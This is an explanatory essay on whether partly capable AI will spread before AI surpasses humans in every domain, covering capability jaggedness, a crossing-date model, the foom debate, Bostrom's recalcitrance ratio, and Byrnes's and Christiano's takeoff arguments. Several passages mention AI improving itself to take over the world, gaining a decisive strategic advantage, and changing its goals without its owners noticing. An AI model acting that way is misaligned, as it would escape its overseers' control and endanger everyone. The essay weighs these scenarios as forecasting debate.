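# Will AI surpass humans in every domain only after partly capable AI is in wide use? Uneven capabilities and the order of arrival

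## What the question asks and what its answer depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already outperform people at some tasks, such as playing chess and predicting protein structures, but do worse than most people at others. Some forecasters expect the first machine that surpasses humans at everything to arrive in a world that already depends on these uneven systems. Others expect it so soon after the first useful systems that those will hardly have had time to spread. The two groups disagree about the order of events, so either could be right whether the machine arrives in 2030 or in 2090. The order matters because living with weaker systems gives a society a chance to adapt to them, and because a developer who jumped straight from weak systems to one that surpasses humans at everything might gain a lead that nobody else could close.

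### Narrow, general and broadly superhuman AI

A narrow AI system does one clearly defined task or a small set of them, and a general system does a wide range. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a general system at roughly human level, though definitions vary. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) rates generality and performance separately. Its lowest level of AI performance is "emerging", equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. The next levels are the 50th ("competent"), 90th and 99th percentiles of adults who have the skill, and the highest is "superhuman", better than all humans. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's structure from its amino-acid sequence, and the chess program Stockfish are narrow and superhuman. ChatGPT in 2023 was general but only emerging, although it was already competent at short essays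 and simple code.

Partly capable AI matches or beats humans in some domains and falls short in others. Stockfish and a chat assistant that can discuss anything are both examples. Broadly superhuman AI is better than human experts in every domain under discussion. The word "every" makes this stricter than most definitions of AGI. The 2023 scheme requires a given level on most tasks, and Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's definition, which Todd compares with others in *Do we already have AGI?*, requires "nearly all" cognitive tasks.

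A capability profile compares a system's performance with that of a stated group of people, domain by domain. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profile of ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to the system and to a large sample of people, then record what share of the people the system beats on each faculty. Jaggedness is the unevenness of such a profile. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) stresses that jaggedness is always relative to people, and also reduces it to a single number, a jaggedness index. Nobody is equally good at everything, and even averages over many people are uneven. A system with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would therefore count as smooth, as would one that beat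 people by the same margin in every domain.

The measured capabilities of AI systems look uneven. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), the systems' strongest capabilities include language, social cognition and semantic memory, which is knowledge of facts and meanings. The weakest include action planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence, which is the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. The systems differed much more in overall level than in how their capabilities ranked from strongest to weakest, so a second system would probably do little to fill the gaps in the first.

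A riddle about a car wash gives an everyday example of uneven capabilities. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the riddle to 53 language models in early 2026. On a single try, 42 of them chose walking, usually mentioning fuel and the environment, and only five chose driving every time in ten tries. Yet according to Todd, leading systems at about the same time performed at expert level on programming tasks several hours long.

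Wunderlich's test appeared on the blog of Opper, a company that runs a gateway to other firms' models, but a controlled experiment found a similar result. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) covers seven open-weight models, for which experimenters can measure the exact probability of each answer. Six of them favoured walking on all six phrasings of the riddle. Hiding or contradicting the distance made every model more likely to choose driving. Changing the stated goal, which is what makes the car necessary, shifted the answers less and in no consistent direction. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias, meaning that the conspicuous number outweighs the unstated condition. Newer models may well get this riddle right.

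AI can be uneven even on a single prompt. Fifteen of Wunderlich's 53 models were right on some tries and wrong on others, with identical wording each time. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) deals with a similar problem, in which a system answers one prompt correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. Such unpredictable failures matter mostly for how fast people adopt a system, because users cannot tell beforehand which requests will go wrong. Jaggedness across domains matters for the order in which AI passes human abilities.

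### Which humans, and which work

Whether AI has surpassed humans in a domain depends on which humans it is compared with. Wunderlich also had 10,000 people answer the riddle, with the same two buttons and no further context, and 71.5% of them chose to drive. GPT-5 was right seven times in ten, so it was about level with the average respondent, but anyone who expects a sensible adult to answer correctly every time would still call it deficient.

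The average adult is one of the lower bars for AI to surpass. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. They distinguish a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties from one that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. Beating the best person in the sample would be a harder test, but they note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. The 2023 levels compare AI with people who have the relevant skill. This is closer to the comparison an employer makes, since, as Todd points out, employers rarely fill a specialised job with a randomly selected person. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets a still higher bar, requiring superintelligence to outperform humanity's collective expertise.

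If AI has to outperform the best living expert rather than the average adult, it surpasses humans later in every domain, and the delay is longer where AI improves more slowly. Other things equal, the higher standard therefore lengthens the time between the first domain in which AI surpasses humans and the last. Two forecasters who use different standards can disagree about the order of events even if they agree about every underlying trend.

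The comparison also depends on which tools the humans have. A reader of Todd's essay objected that a mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without, and more capable still with mathematical software. In 2023, Morris and colleagues left open whether the humans' tools should include ones that contain AI. Their example was a self-driving car, which should be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids. If the reference group can use partly capable AI, it becomes harder to beat as that AI spreads, and AI takes longer to surpass it in the last domains.

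*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the more basic objection that "human-level" names no definite property of a system, because people differ enormously, there is no canonical set of tasks, and there is no agreed way to combine abilities. That seems right as a criticism of one-line definitions of AGI. The question of order can still be asked given a list of domains and a stated reference for each, though the answer holds only for that list.

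Physical work is the largest item that a list of domains can include or leave out. The 2023 levels leave it out, partly because physical capabilities seemed to lag behind the rest. The 2016 and 2022 expert surveys make no such exception. They define high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines doing "every task better and more cheaply than human workers" (quoted in AI Impacts 2014, on a page updated later). AI will probably surpass humans late in cooking, nursing and plumbing. Including them makes it easier for partly capable systems to come into wide use first, so a version limited to cognitive work is a harder test of the claim.

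The survey definition also includes cost. AI Impacts distinguishes AI that can match a human at any price from AI that can do so at a human's price. Matching a human at any price matters for what a determined government or laboratory could do, while matching one at a human's price matters for the labour market. A system that outperforms the experts but costs a thousand times their wages has reached the capability threshold, and the time until it becomes affordable is part of the delay before wide use.

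### What counts as wide use

"Widely deployed" can mean that many people use a technology or that the economy has come to depend on it, and these can happen years apart. A chat assistant can reach an enormous number of people through a browser, while a hospital or a bank has to change its procedures, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) draws on the economics of general-purpose technologies, in which a general technology changes a society only if it also keeps improving, pervades the economy and gives rise to complementary inventions. The deployment lag, which is the time between a capability first existing and its being widely used, is therefore short if we count users and much longer if we wait for the economy to depend on it.

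METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists some definitions of AGI that depend on economic effects, such as a sum of $100 billion. If AI must have already transformed the economy to count as AGI, then wide use comes first by definition, and we learn nothing about the order of arrival. The expert surveys avoid this problem with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

The claim is already true, and so trivial, if narrow tools count as partly capable AI. Spelling checkers and chess programs have been better than most people at their one task for years, and millions use them. AI Impacts observes that even a microscope is "super-human" in the sense that a company may pay more for it than for a person. The claim becomes worth arguing about when the systems in wide use are strong in important domains, such as programming, medicine or scientific research.

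### The claim as a comparison of dates

Each domain has a crossing date, the date on which AI first passes the human reference level in it. Broadly superhuman AI arrives at the last crossing date. Partly capable AI comes into wide use at the first crossing date plus the deployment lag. The claim therefore holds if

first crossing date + deployment lag < last crossing date,

or, in other words, if the gap between the first and last crossings is longer than the lag.

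An artificial example shows how much turns on the numbers. Suppose there are twenty domains, and their crossing dates are independent draws from one normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ. Statisticians worked out long ago how far apart the smallest and largest of n such draws lie on average, because factories use the result to monitor the quality of their output. The rule, as Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()* states it, is that the expected gap equals a constant d2(n) times σ. The table in SPC for Excel's *Control Chart Constants* gives a constant of 3.735 for twenty draws and 5.015 for a hundred. With a deployment lag of four years, which is also invented for the purpose, the results are these:

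| Standard deviation of crossing dates | Expected gap, 20 domains | Expected gap, 100 domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | 1.9 years: claim fails | 2.5 years: claim fails |
| 1 year | 3.7 years: claim fails, narrowly | 5.0 years: claim holds |
| 2 years | 7.5 years: claim holds | 10.0 years: claim holds |

Chance makes little difference at the extremes of σ. With twenty domains and a σ of two years, the gap has a standard deviation of about a year and a half, so a gap under four years would be rare. With a σ of one year, the expected gap is close enough to four years that chance could decide the outcome.

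The two columns of the middle row describe the same technology and differ only in how finely they divide human ability. In their paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues list frameworks with ten to twenty cognitive categories, a US government catalogue of 232 work activities, and a European one of about 14,000 skills. A finer division reveals more areas where AI lags, and a system has to surpass humans in all of them.

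The independence assumption overstates this effect. If someone splits "writing" into fifty kinds of writing, AI will pass most of them at about the same time, and the gap will grow far less than the table implies. Shared causes such as cheaper computing also shrink the gap, because variation that moves all the crossing dates together doesn't spread them apart. If every pair of dates had a correlation of 0.5, the expected gap for twenty domains with σ at two years would fall from 7.5 years to 5.3. The bell curve, however, understates the gap, because it makes it very unlikely that any domain trails the others by decades. If skilled manual work trails by that much, its crossing date is the last one, and the spread among the other domains hardly affects the gap.

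The word "every" also affects the expected gap. With σ at two years, the gap would be nearly a year shorter if broadly superhuman AI could miss one of the twenty domains. Requiring more than one early crossing makes a bigger difference. If the AI in wide use must beat humans in half the domains, the deployment lag starts at the midpoint, on average only 3.7 years before the last crossing, and a four-year lag is slightly too long. The same imaginary history therefore supports the claim when one early crossing is enough, but not when half the domains are required.

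In the calculations so far, passing humans in one domain has not affected when AI passes them in others. It may well do so, because some of the domains that AI passes early could be ones that help people build better AI. If σ is two years and progress speeds up once AI has passed half the domains, partly capable AI still has the 3.7 years before that midpoint to spread. The remaining progress would then have to run about fourteen times faster than before to bring the whole gap under four years. If the acceleration began earlier, a smaller speedup could be enough. AI might also shorten the lag, for instance by doing the integration work that now holds firms back.

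The phrase "AI first passes" is a simplification, because different systems may lead in different domains, as AlphaFold and a chat assistant do. In that case, no broadly superhuman system exists on the last crossing date unless someone has already combined them. How much this matters depends on what counts as one system. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate a system together with its built-in tools and modules, so a general model that calls on specialised programs could count as one system.

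The first system to pass humans in the last domain will usually be far beyond them in most of the others. In the twenty-domain example with σ at two years, AI will by then have been ahead of the reference group for 3.7 years in the average domain. AI Impacts similarly argued that a machine at least as good as a human at each mental skill would in practice be much better at many of them, and might look less "human-level" than "very super-human". *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) warns that AI's worst skill, which may seem a cautious measure, is a lagging indicator when abilities are very uneven, so large consequences can arrive while that skill is still below human level. AI's arrival can therefore look sudden even after a long approach. An observer who watched only the weakest domain would see a system fail for years and then, at its first success, exceed people in nearly every domain.

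The answer depends on three quantities: how far apart the crossing dates are (the dates when AI surpasses humans in each domain), how long deployment lags behind capability, and how much, if at all, early crossings speed up later ones. Ben Garfinkel describes two scenarios at opposite extremes of the first quantity. In his "brain in a box" scenario, weak, narrow AI is abruptly followed by one system with human-like general ability, so the crossings bunch together. In his "smooth expansion" scenario, they are spread over years.

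## 2008 to 2014: the case for a sudden jump to general AI

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (as reproduced on organism.earth). Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one than people can, and the better one could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the machine the last invention that people need ever make. He was in favour of building one, and wrote in the paper's opening sentence that human survival depends on doing so early.

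Good's machine is broadly superhuman AI, with physical work left out. His argument starts once that machine exists, so it doesn't directly imply anything about how widely people will use weaker AI before then. Good saw that the computers of his time were better than people at routine calculation and worse at imagination. But a machine could start the explosion without surpassing people at everything, as long as it surpassed them at designing machines. The remaining domains could follow soon after, even if AI passes people at machine design early. Weaker systems will have had years to spread if machine design is one of the last domains. Good also assumed that better machines would not become so hard to design that progress slowed down.

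### A few deep insights or thousands of small ones

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, a process they called "foom". Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought general intelligence depends on a few insights into the architecture of a mind, so a small project that found them could get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought it depends on a large stock of knowledge and tools, which many people build up slowly and share across an economy. In a chapter called "I Heart Cyc" he praised Cyc, a project whose staff had been entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand since the 1980s. He thought AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little.

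Hanson expected people to copy human brains into software and run the copies cheaply, with vast effects on wages and growth, as Häggström (2013) explained in a review of the book. Yudkowsky gave more credence to an AI that improves itself until, within weeks or even hours, it can take over the world. An emulated brain would presumably have all the mental abilities of the original person, so Hanson's scenario also includes a jump in generality. But he rejected the idea that one project could turn such a jump into a lead over the whole economy.

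Hanson began the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. His nearest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build still better ones. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern tools on a visit to the future would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

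Yudkowsky answered that the Engelbart case lacked what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's team improved its tools, but its members kept the same brains. An AI that redesigned itself would improve the part that does the designing. This difference makes Engelbart's case weak evidence about self-improving minds, though it is still good evidence that people can understand the key ideas correctly and have most of the work left to do.

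Hanson also listed conditions under which the best competitor in a field ends up far ahead of the others. One was "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices. Another was secrecy, since rivals copy what leaks out. He thought information had come to leak more easily over history, and that this was why farming and industry had spread more evenly than the earliest form of life, which seems to have wiped out all its rivals. Lumpiness matters much more than secrecy for the order of arrival. If a single discovery leaked at once to a hundred laboratories, no laboratory would have much of a lead, but the discovery would still bring general AI into a world that had seen little of it.

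### What separates humans from chimpanzees

Humans are the main example of intelligence advancing in sudden jumps. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander reconstructs Yudkowsky's argument, which starts from neuron counts. These rose roughly fourfold from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee, and roughly fourfold again from chimpanzee to human. The first increase produced a cleverer monkey, while the second led to language, mathematics, nuclear weapons and spacecraft. Steady growth in brain size therefore had modest practical effects for a very long time and then enormous ones. If AI develops the same way, the systems just before the transition could be useful toys and specialists, and their successors could do nearly everything.

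Alexander also applies the timescale of human evolution to AI. Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor about seven million years ago, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of the history of AI since 1955 is about one year. He calls the comparison forced, and nothing suggests that the two histories run at proportional speeds. But the comparison illustrates how a transition that took many generations in animals could happen in AI before a hospital had time to change its procedures.

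In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) makes a version of this argument that relies less on dates. He argues that the human brain's algorithm must be simple enough to fit in a small genome, and that little evolution happened between chimpanzees and us. Yet the same unmodified brain design was enough for farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which AI researchers have yet to find.

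The comparison with chimpanzees shows that a small change in a mind's mechanism can have very large practical effects. It also undermines some quick arguments against a jump, such as the argument that brains are already about as efficient as physics allows and that intelligence takes computing power in predictable amounts. In the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on doom from foom 2*, a reader objected that this argument seems equally to rule out the gap between humans and other animals.

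The comparison supports a forecast only if engineers come upon general intelligence as evolution did, as a by-product. Paul Christiano, debating Yudkowsky in 2021, replied that evolution was not selecting for technology, whereas AI companies constantly look for useful abilities and would find the easy gains early. People with essentially modern brains lived by foraging for most of their history, and their descendants needed thousands of years of accumulated knowledge to build a rocket. This long delay fits Hanson's emphasis on shared content, but an AI would not have to repeat it, because it could read what people have already written down.

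### Machines that do nothing until the last part is in

A device can have most of the parts it needs and still be useless. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky's examples include the Wright brothers, who built the first aeroplane that flew at all rather than enlarging one that almost flew, and the atomic bomb, which had no slightly worse version to serve as a warning. If AI also lacks a part essential to general intelligence, it could stay unimpressive until someone adds that part.

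Whether engineers face such a threshold may depend on how they try to build general AI. A commenter on Byrnes's essay *Foom and Doom 1* argued that evolution keeps only changes that are a net benefit, so the brain must consist of many innovations that were each useful on their own, though one of them could still account for most of the total value. Another commenter replied that people developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines, but someone who took a modern engine apart and copied it piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place. AI researchers who tried to copy the brain could be in the same position.

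Thresholds can also appear when no part is missing. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year from a tiny starting value. The rise from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes the whole of society, even though the underlying progress is equally fast in both years. It is therefore hard to settle whether AI advances "smoothly" until both sides say what they are measuring, and the order of arrival depends on when systems become useful enough to adopt.

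Hanson replies that history contains few discoveries of the required kind. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage from *The Age of Em* in which he describes the scenario as a small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, finding one big innovation in AI architecture. He considers this much lumpier than past innovation in tools, computers or machine learning. In a later passage, included in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, he adds that recent machine learning systems seem fairly close to one another in ability. By 2023 he put the probability of the full disaster scenario at much less than one percent. His reasons, quoted in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), are that very lumpy advances are rare, that technologies which improve abilities across the board are rare, and that projects rarely keep powerful technologies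 secret for long.

The low figure is for a scenario that also requires the AI to become an agent and change its goals radically without its owners noticing. A sudden arrival alone requires much less. The rare features may also occur together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that lumpiness, breadth and secrecy each have a one in ten chance. If they are independent, the chance of all three is one in a thousand. But a breakthrough in the core of general intelligence would be broad by nature, which raises the chance to one in a hundred. The order of events does not depend on secrecy, and dropping that requirement raises the chance to one in ten. Hanson's historical point still supports the low starting figure for lumpiness. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare, citing wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin as exceptions.

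### Self-improvement and Bostrom's relation

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the speed of an intelligence explosion as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort that each further gain requires. No one has a unit for either, so the relation cannot produce a forecast by itself, but it is useful for working out what a particular forecast assumes.

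Suppose a system's intelligence, *I*, starts at 1, the point at which the system contributes as much to its own improvement as its human designers do. The time *I* takes to reach 20 depends entirely on how optimisation power and recalcitrance change as *I* rises. The numbers are invented, and time is in years.

| Who does the improving | Optimisation power | Recalcitrance | Time from 1 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
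| Human designers only | 1 | 1 | 19 years |
| The system | *I* | 1 | 3 years |
| The system, and gains get harder | *I* | *I* | 19 years |
| The system, and gains get much harder | *I* | *I*² | about 200 years |
| Human designers only, and gains are easy | 1 | 0.05 | about 11 months |

When the system improves itself and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential, as Good expected. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, it cancels out the feedback, and progress is no faster than with human designers alone. Progress starts at the same rate in the first four cases, so someone watching the first few weeks could not tell an intelligence explosion from slow progress. In the last case, the jump happens without self-improvement.

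If deployment takes four years, as in my earlier example, a three-year climb would end before systems from its early stages came into wide use.

Less capable systems could still have spread in the decades before the starting point. So the self-improvement argument implies little prior AI only if AI becomes good at research before it becomes good at much else that people will pay for.

Yudkowsky's case for low recalcitrance relies partly on speed. In a 2013 paper that Alexander quotes, Yudkowsky imagined minds that run a million times faster than ours. They would think for a subjective year every 31 seconds, and the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing would pass in about 21 hours. Such minds would probably not need a year and a half to double the density of transistors, as human engineers did. But Alexander notes that other inputs would then become the limit, since factories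 and physical experiments do not speed up when designers think faster. One participant in the *Contra Yudkowsky* discussion expected software improvements worth a factor of about 100 over six to twelve months before slow changes to hardware became necessary. That is very fast by ordinary standards, but much slower than the factor of 10,000 within days that some foom stories involve.

Hanson objected to Bostrom's argument because the rest of the world is also trying to innovate, and he asked how one small project could outdo everyone else combined. A project that supplies a ten-thousandth of the world's research effort can advance faster than everyone else together only if its recalcitrance is less than a ten-thousandth of theirs. Even a self-improving project needs an exceptional discovery at the start, unless it is already a large part of the field.

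### Byrnes and the search for a new paradigm

Byrnes builds his case on that exceptional discovery. He expects that language models will never reach superintelligence, which he defines as AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially all domains. Instead, he expects someone to find a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the brain's. Once it does anything impressive, he guesses, zero to 30 person-years of research will be enough to make it superintelligent. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence. He expects this last stage to take two years at most, and thinks a single training run might be enough.

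In Bostrom's terms, Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low from the first impressive result onwards, as in the last row of the table. AI that improves AI would only shorten a period that was already short. He also thinks training would need little computing power, perhaps a single gaming graphics card, so developers would have no urgent need for revenue. An engineer could achieve more by improving the model than by preparing it for customers. Byrnes therefore thinks the new kind of AI probably won't be deployed before it is superintelligent, and he doubts that its developers will use it much even internally.

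Language models acquire abilities quickly by imitating human text, but Byrnes thinks this method limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, like AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Such a system needs a great deal of work to reach the level of a skilled human and little more to go well beyond it, so most of the work comes before the first impressive result.

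In the comments, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed nearly every step of the argument. He expects a weaker version of any new paradigm to come first, running on huge clusters of computers long before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could combine it with language models or give it far more human data to imitate than a brain ever gets, and either would make the transition more gradual. He estimated that even in Go, going from the level of a skilled human to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. Byrnes answered that imitation would probably hinder a system that learns by understanding, since a thoughtful person who hears a baffling remark asks what it means instead of repeating it.

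Byrnes had compared language models to the older Go programs, which played quite well before AlphaGo surpassed them. Greenblatt's best point is that if this analogy holds, language models will automate a substantial share of human work before the new paradigm arrives, which is very different from a "brain in a box in a basement."

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, also by Alexander, he asks how new the paradigm has to be. He treats AI methods as a family tree, from neural networks in the 1950s through modern deep learning around 2010 to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. He expects AGI to use neural networks and probably deep learning too. The more recently AGI's branch split from that of language models, the more of today's hardware and expertise would carry over. That would speed up the new paradigm's development but also make the paradigm easier to combine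 with existing products, as Greenblatt expects.

Yudkowsky's recent work depends less on a new paradigm. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Their fictional example is a new model from an AI company in a world that already has chatbots. Their warning is about whether people could control such a system, and it would apply equally after twenty years of living with weaker ones. The book therefore supports a sudden jump much less directly than Yudkowsky's 2008 posts did.

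### What today's models can tell us about a later jump

Hundreds of millions of people could use language models every day without making Byrnes's scenario much less likely. If he is right, superintelligence will come from a different technology. The adoption of language models shows how fast firms take them up, and their steady improvement shows how they respond to more data and computing power, but neither shows how long a brain-like system would remain mediocre. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from early 2026, he agrees with a comparison to aeroplanes and rockets. A better heat shield doesn't improve an aeroplane, so people who judge rocket research by its benefits to aviation will dismiss it until a rocket flies.

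Byrnes expects language models to be better, cheaper and far more widespread when superintelligence arrives. On his account, then, partly capable AI does come into wide use first. But the world would lack experience with weaker versions of the AI that surpasses humans. People could spend years adapting to chat assistants and still learn little about a system that works on other principles. Byrnes can therefore accept the claim about order but deny that it offers much comfort to anyone who values that order as a chance to practise.

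Byrnes's position would be most plainly refuted if language models reached superintelligence themselves, and he wrote in 2025 that we would probably find out quite soon. A nearer test comes from his example of what existing AI could not do: write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars of annual revenue without human help. He also proposes sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data, and predicts that they would not build up new knowledge the way humanity did. Nobody can run that experiment, but a smaller one is feasible. Byrnes guesses that if he spent a year inventing a complicated programming language in private, a coding model would be worse at using it than he is.

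The progress of coding models has already led him to revise his view. He used to say that language models would plateau, but in the interview he withdrew the word, because they can keep improving in some respects while never matching the brain in others. He conceded that if he had been forced to guess, he would have been surprised by how capable they had become. The revised view is more plausible but harder to test, because it can accommodate success at any particular task.

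Widespread unemployment with no sign of superintelligence would be only moderate evidence against Byrnes, who expects catastrophe or utopia to come before mass job loss. He declined to name an unemployment rate because language models might take over jobs that involve little invention of new concepts. It would be much stronger evidence if a new AI paradigm was plainly useful, attracted hundreds of person-years of research and still remained below human level. That would contradict his claim that getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence takes little work, and it would give weaker versions of the new AI time to spread.

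## 2018 to 2021: the case that weaker systems come first

Byrnes expects the decisive kind of AI to stay mediocre too briefly for anyone to sell it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" that technologies people badly want rarely develop this way. Takeoff here means the period between AI that matters economically and AI far beyond humans. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of Christiano's later debate with Yudkowsky, traces their disagreement to this essay.

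The basic argument is that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so someone builds it first. A slightly worse version of a powerful general AI would affect the world almost as much as the full version. So by the time the full version arrives, weaker systems will already have transformed the world.

Whether someone builds the worse version first depends on how many people are trying. Christiano gives the example of a company that can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, he argues, someone could almost certainly have raised half as much to train an AI that would merely transform the world, and six months of enormous profits would have made this worthwhile. This assumes that investors see the opportunity coming, which Christiano expects, and that half the money buys a useful share of the ability. In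 a neglected field with a handful of researchers, one good idea could add as much as years of earlier progress.

The argument depends more on the claim that the worse version is nearly as valuable, and the obvious objection to that claim is the comparison with chimpanzees. Christiano answered that engineers aim for usefulness and evolution did not. He concluded that an AI at a chimpanzee's level, but designed to be useful, would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in the world of 2018, which is Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

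Christiano answers most other arguments for a jump by pointing to an intermediate stage. He argues that today's AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be quick to deploy, so AI in between will take an intermediate time. Before anyone has an AI that is great at improving itself, someone will have one that is mediocre at it. If general ability is very useful, designers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early, and the first general systems will be weak. These answers make an intermediate stage plausible but leave open how long it would last, which could be five years or five days.

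### How often technologies jump

Christiano thinks history strongly supports his argument, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. In a 2020 study of discontinuous progress, AI Impacts looked for such exceptions in 37 technological trends, including the span of the longest bridge, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the power of explosives relative to their weight. It found ten sudden improvements that each clearly amounted to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, including the first atomic bombs, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the George Washington Bridge in New York.

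The study found ten large jumps in 37 trends, but many of the trends were included because someone suspected a jump, so the ratio overstates how often a technology picked at random would jump. A large jump may also matter little outside its field, as when a bridge far longer than the previous record holder changed few people's lives. The study is still evidence against the view that technology always advances smoothly, since the atomic bomb was both a very large jump and immediately important.

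Weaker technologies were in wide use before several of these jumps. Armies had used chemical explosives for centuries before the first atomic bombs in 1945, and ships had long carried passengers across the Atlantic when the first aeroplane crossed it non-stop. A large jump in AI could likewise come after decades of widespread, partly capable AI. Christiano's argument also implies that the weaker systems will be nearly as powerful as the final one.

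### Doubling the world economy

Christiano proposed a test to make the disagreement precise. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four years have to end before the one year begins, because otherwise any one-year doubling in a growing economy would lie inside a four-year doubling, and no takeoff could count as fast.

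Output that grows 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. Christiano believed that AI powerful enough for, say, 50 percent growth would come before AI powerful enough for 100 percent, and that the gap would probably be years rather than months or decades.

Calling this "slow" has caused much confusion. Bostrom had used "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. Many of Christiano's slow takeoffs are therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition. A slow takeoff can also bring disruption earlier than a fast one. If AI far beyond humans arrives in 2045, 2044 could be a fairly ordinary year in a fast takeoff, while in a slow one the world economy might already have doubled between 2038 and 2042. *"Slow" takeoff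 is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that people will hear "slow" as a forecast that AI is further away, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

Yudkowsky objected that the comparison assumes superintelligence arrives on the same date whether takeoff is slow or fast. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, so they may also expect AI's large effects at a later date. This is a fair objection to the claim that a slow takeoff brings those effects sooner. But the order of arrival depends on how long weaker systems matter before the strongest one exists, and a slow takeoff lengthens that period.

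Economic history mostly fits Christiano's pattern. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies the test to periods of any length, checking whether each doubling of world output came after an earlier doubling that took no more than four times as long. The industrial revolution fit the pattern, but there were two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around and after the beginning of farming, though it probably had not doubled in the previous 24,000 years.

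Estimates for prehistory are sparse, and AI Impacts is less sure of the earlier case. Still, the beginning of farming is one of the very few times humanity has adopted a new way of producing things. If AI is a change on that scale, the long period of smoother growth since 3000 BC is weaker evidence than its length would suggest.

Christiano's test is far more demanding than the claim that partly capable AI will be widely used first. If AI-driven growth passes the test, weaker AI will almost certainly have been in wide use. But the claim may still be true if growth fails the test, because hundreds of millions of people can use a technology that adds only one percent to world output.

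### General ability without one general agent

Christiano's "slightly worse version" is naturally a weaker form of the same general system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether there must be one such system. He described a world of comprehensive AI services, in which separate systems translate, design circuits, prove theorems or plan deliveries. Each performs a bounded task with limited resources and delivers a result. People could buy superhuman ability in any field without anyone owning an agent with all these abilities and long-term goals of its own.

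"Comprehensive" services include developing new services. When a customer needs something that no existing system does, AI tools help engineers build and test one that does. AI can also speed up AI research this way, with some systems proposing designs, others running experiments, and people choosing what to pursue. Good's feedback loop still operates, but across an industry instead of within a single machine that rewrites itself.

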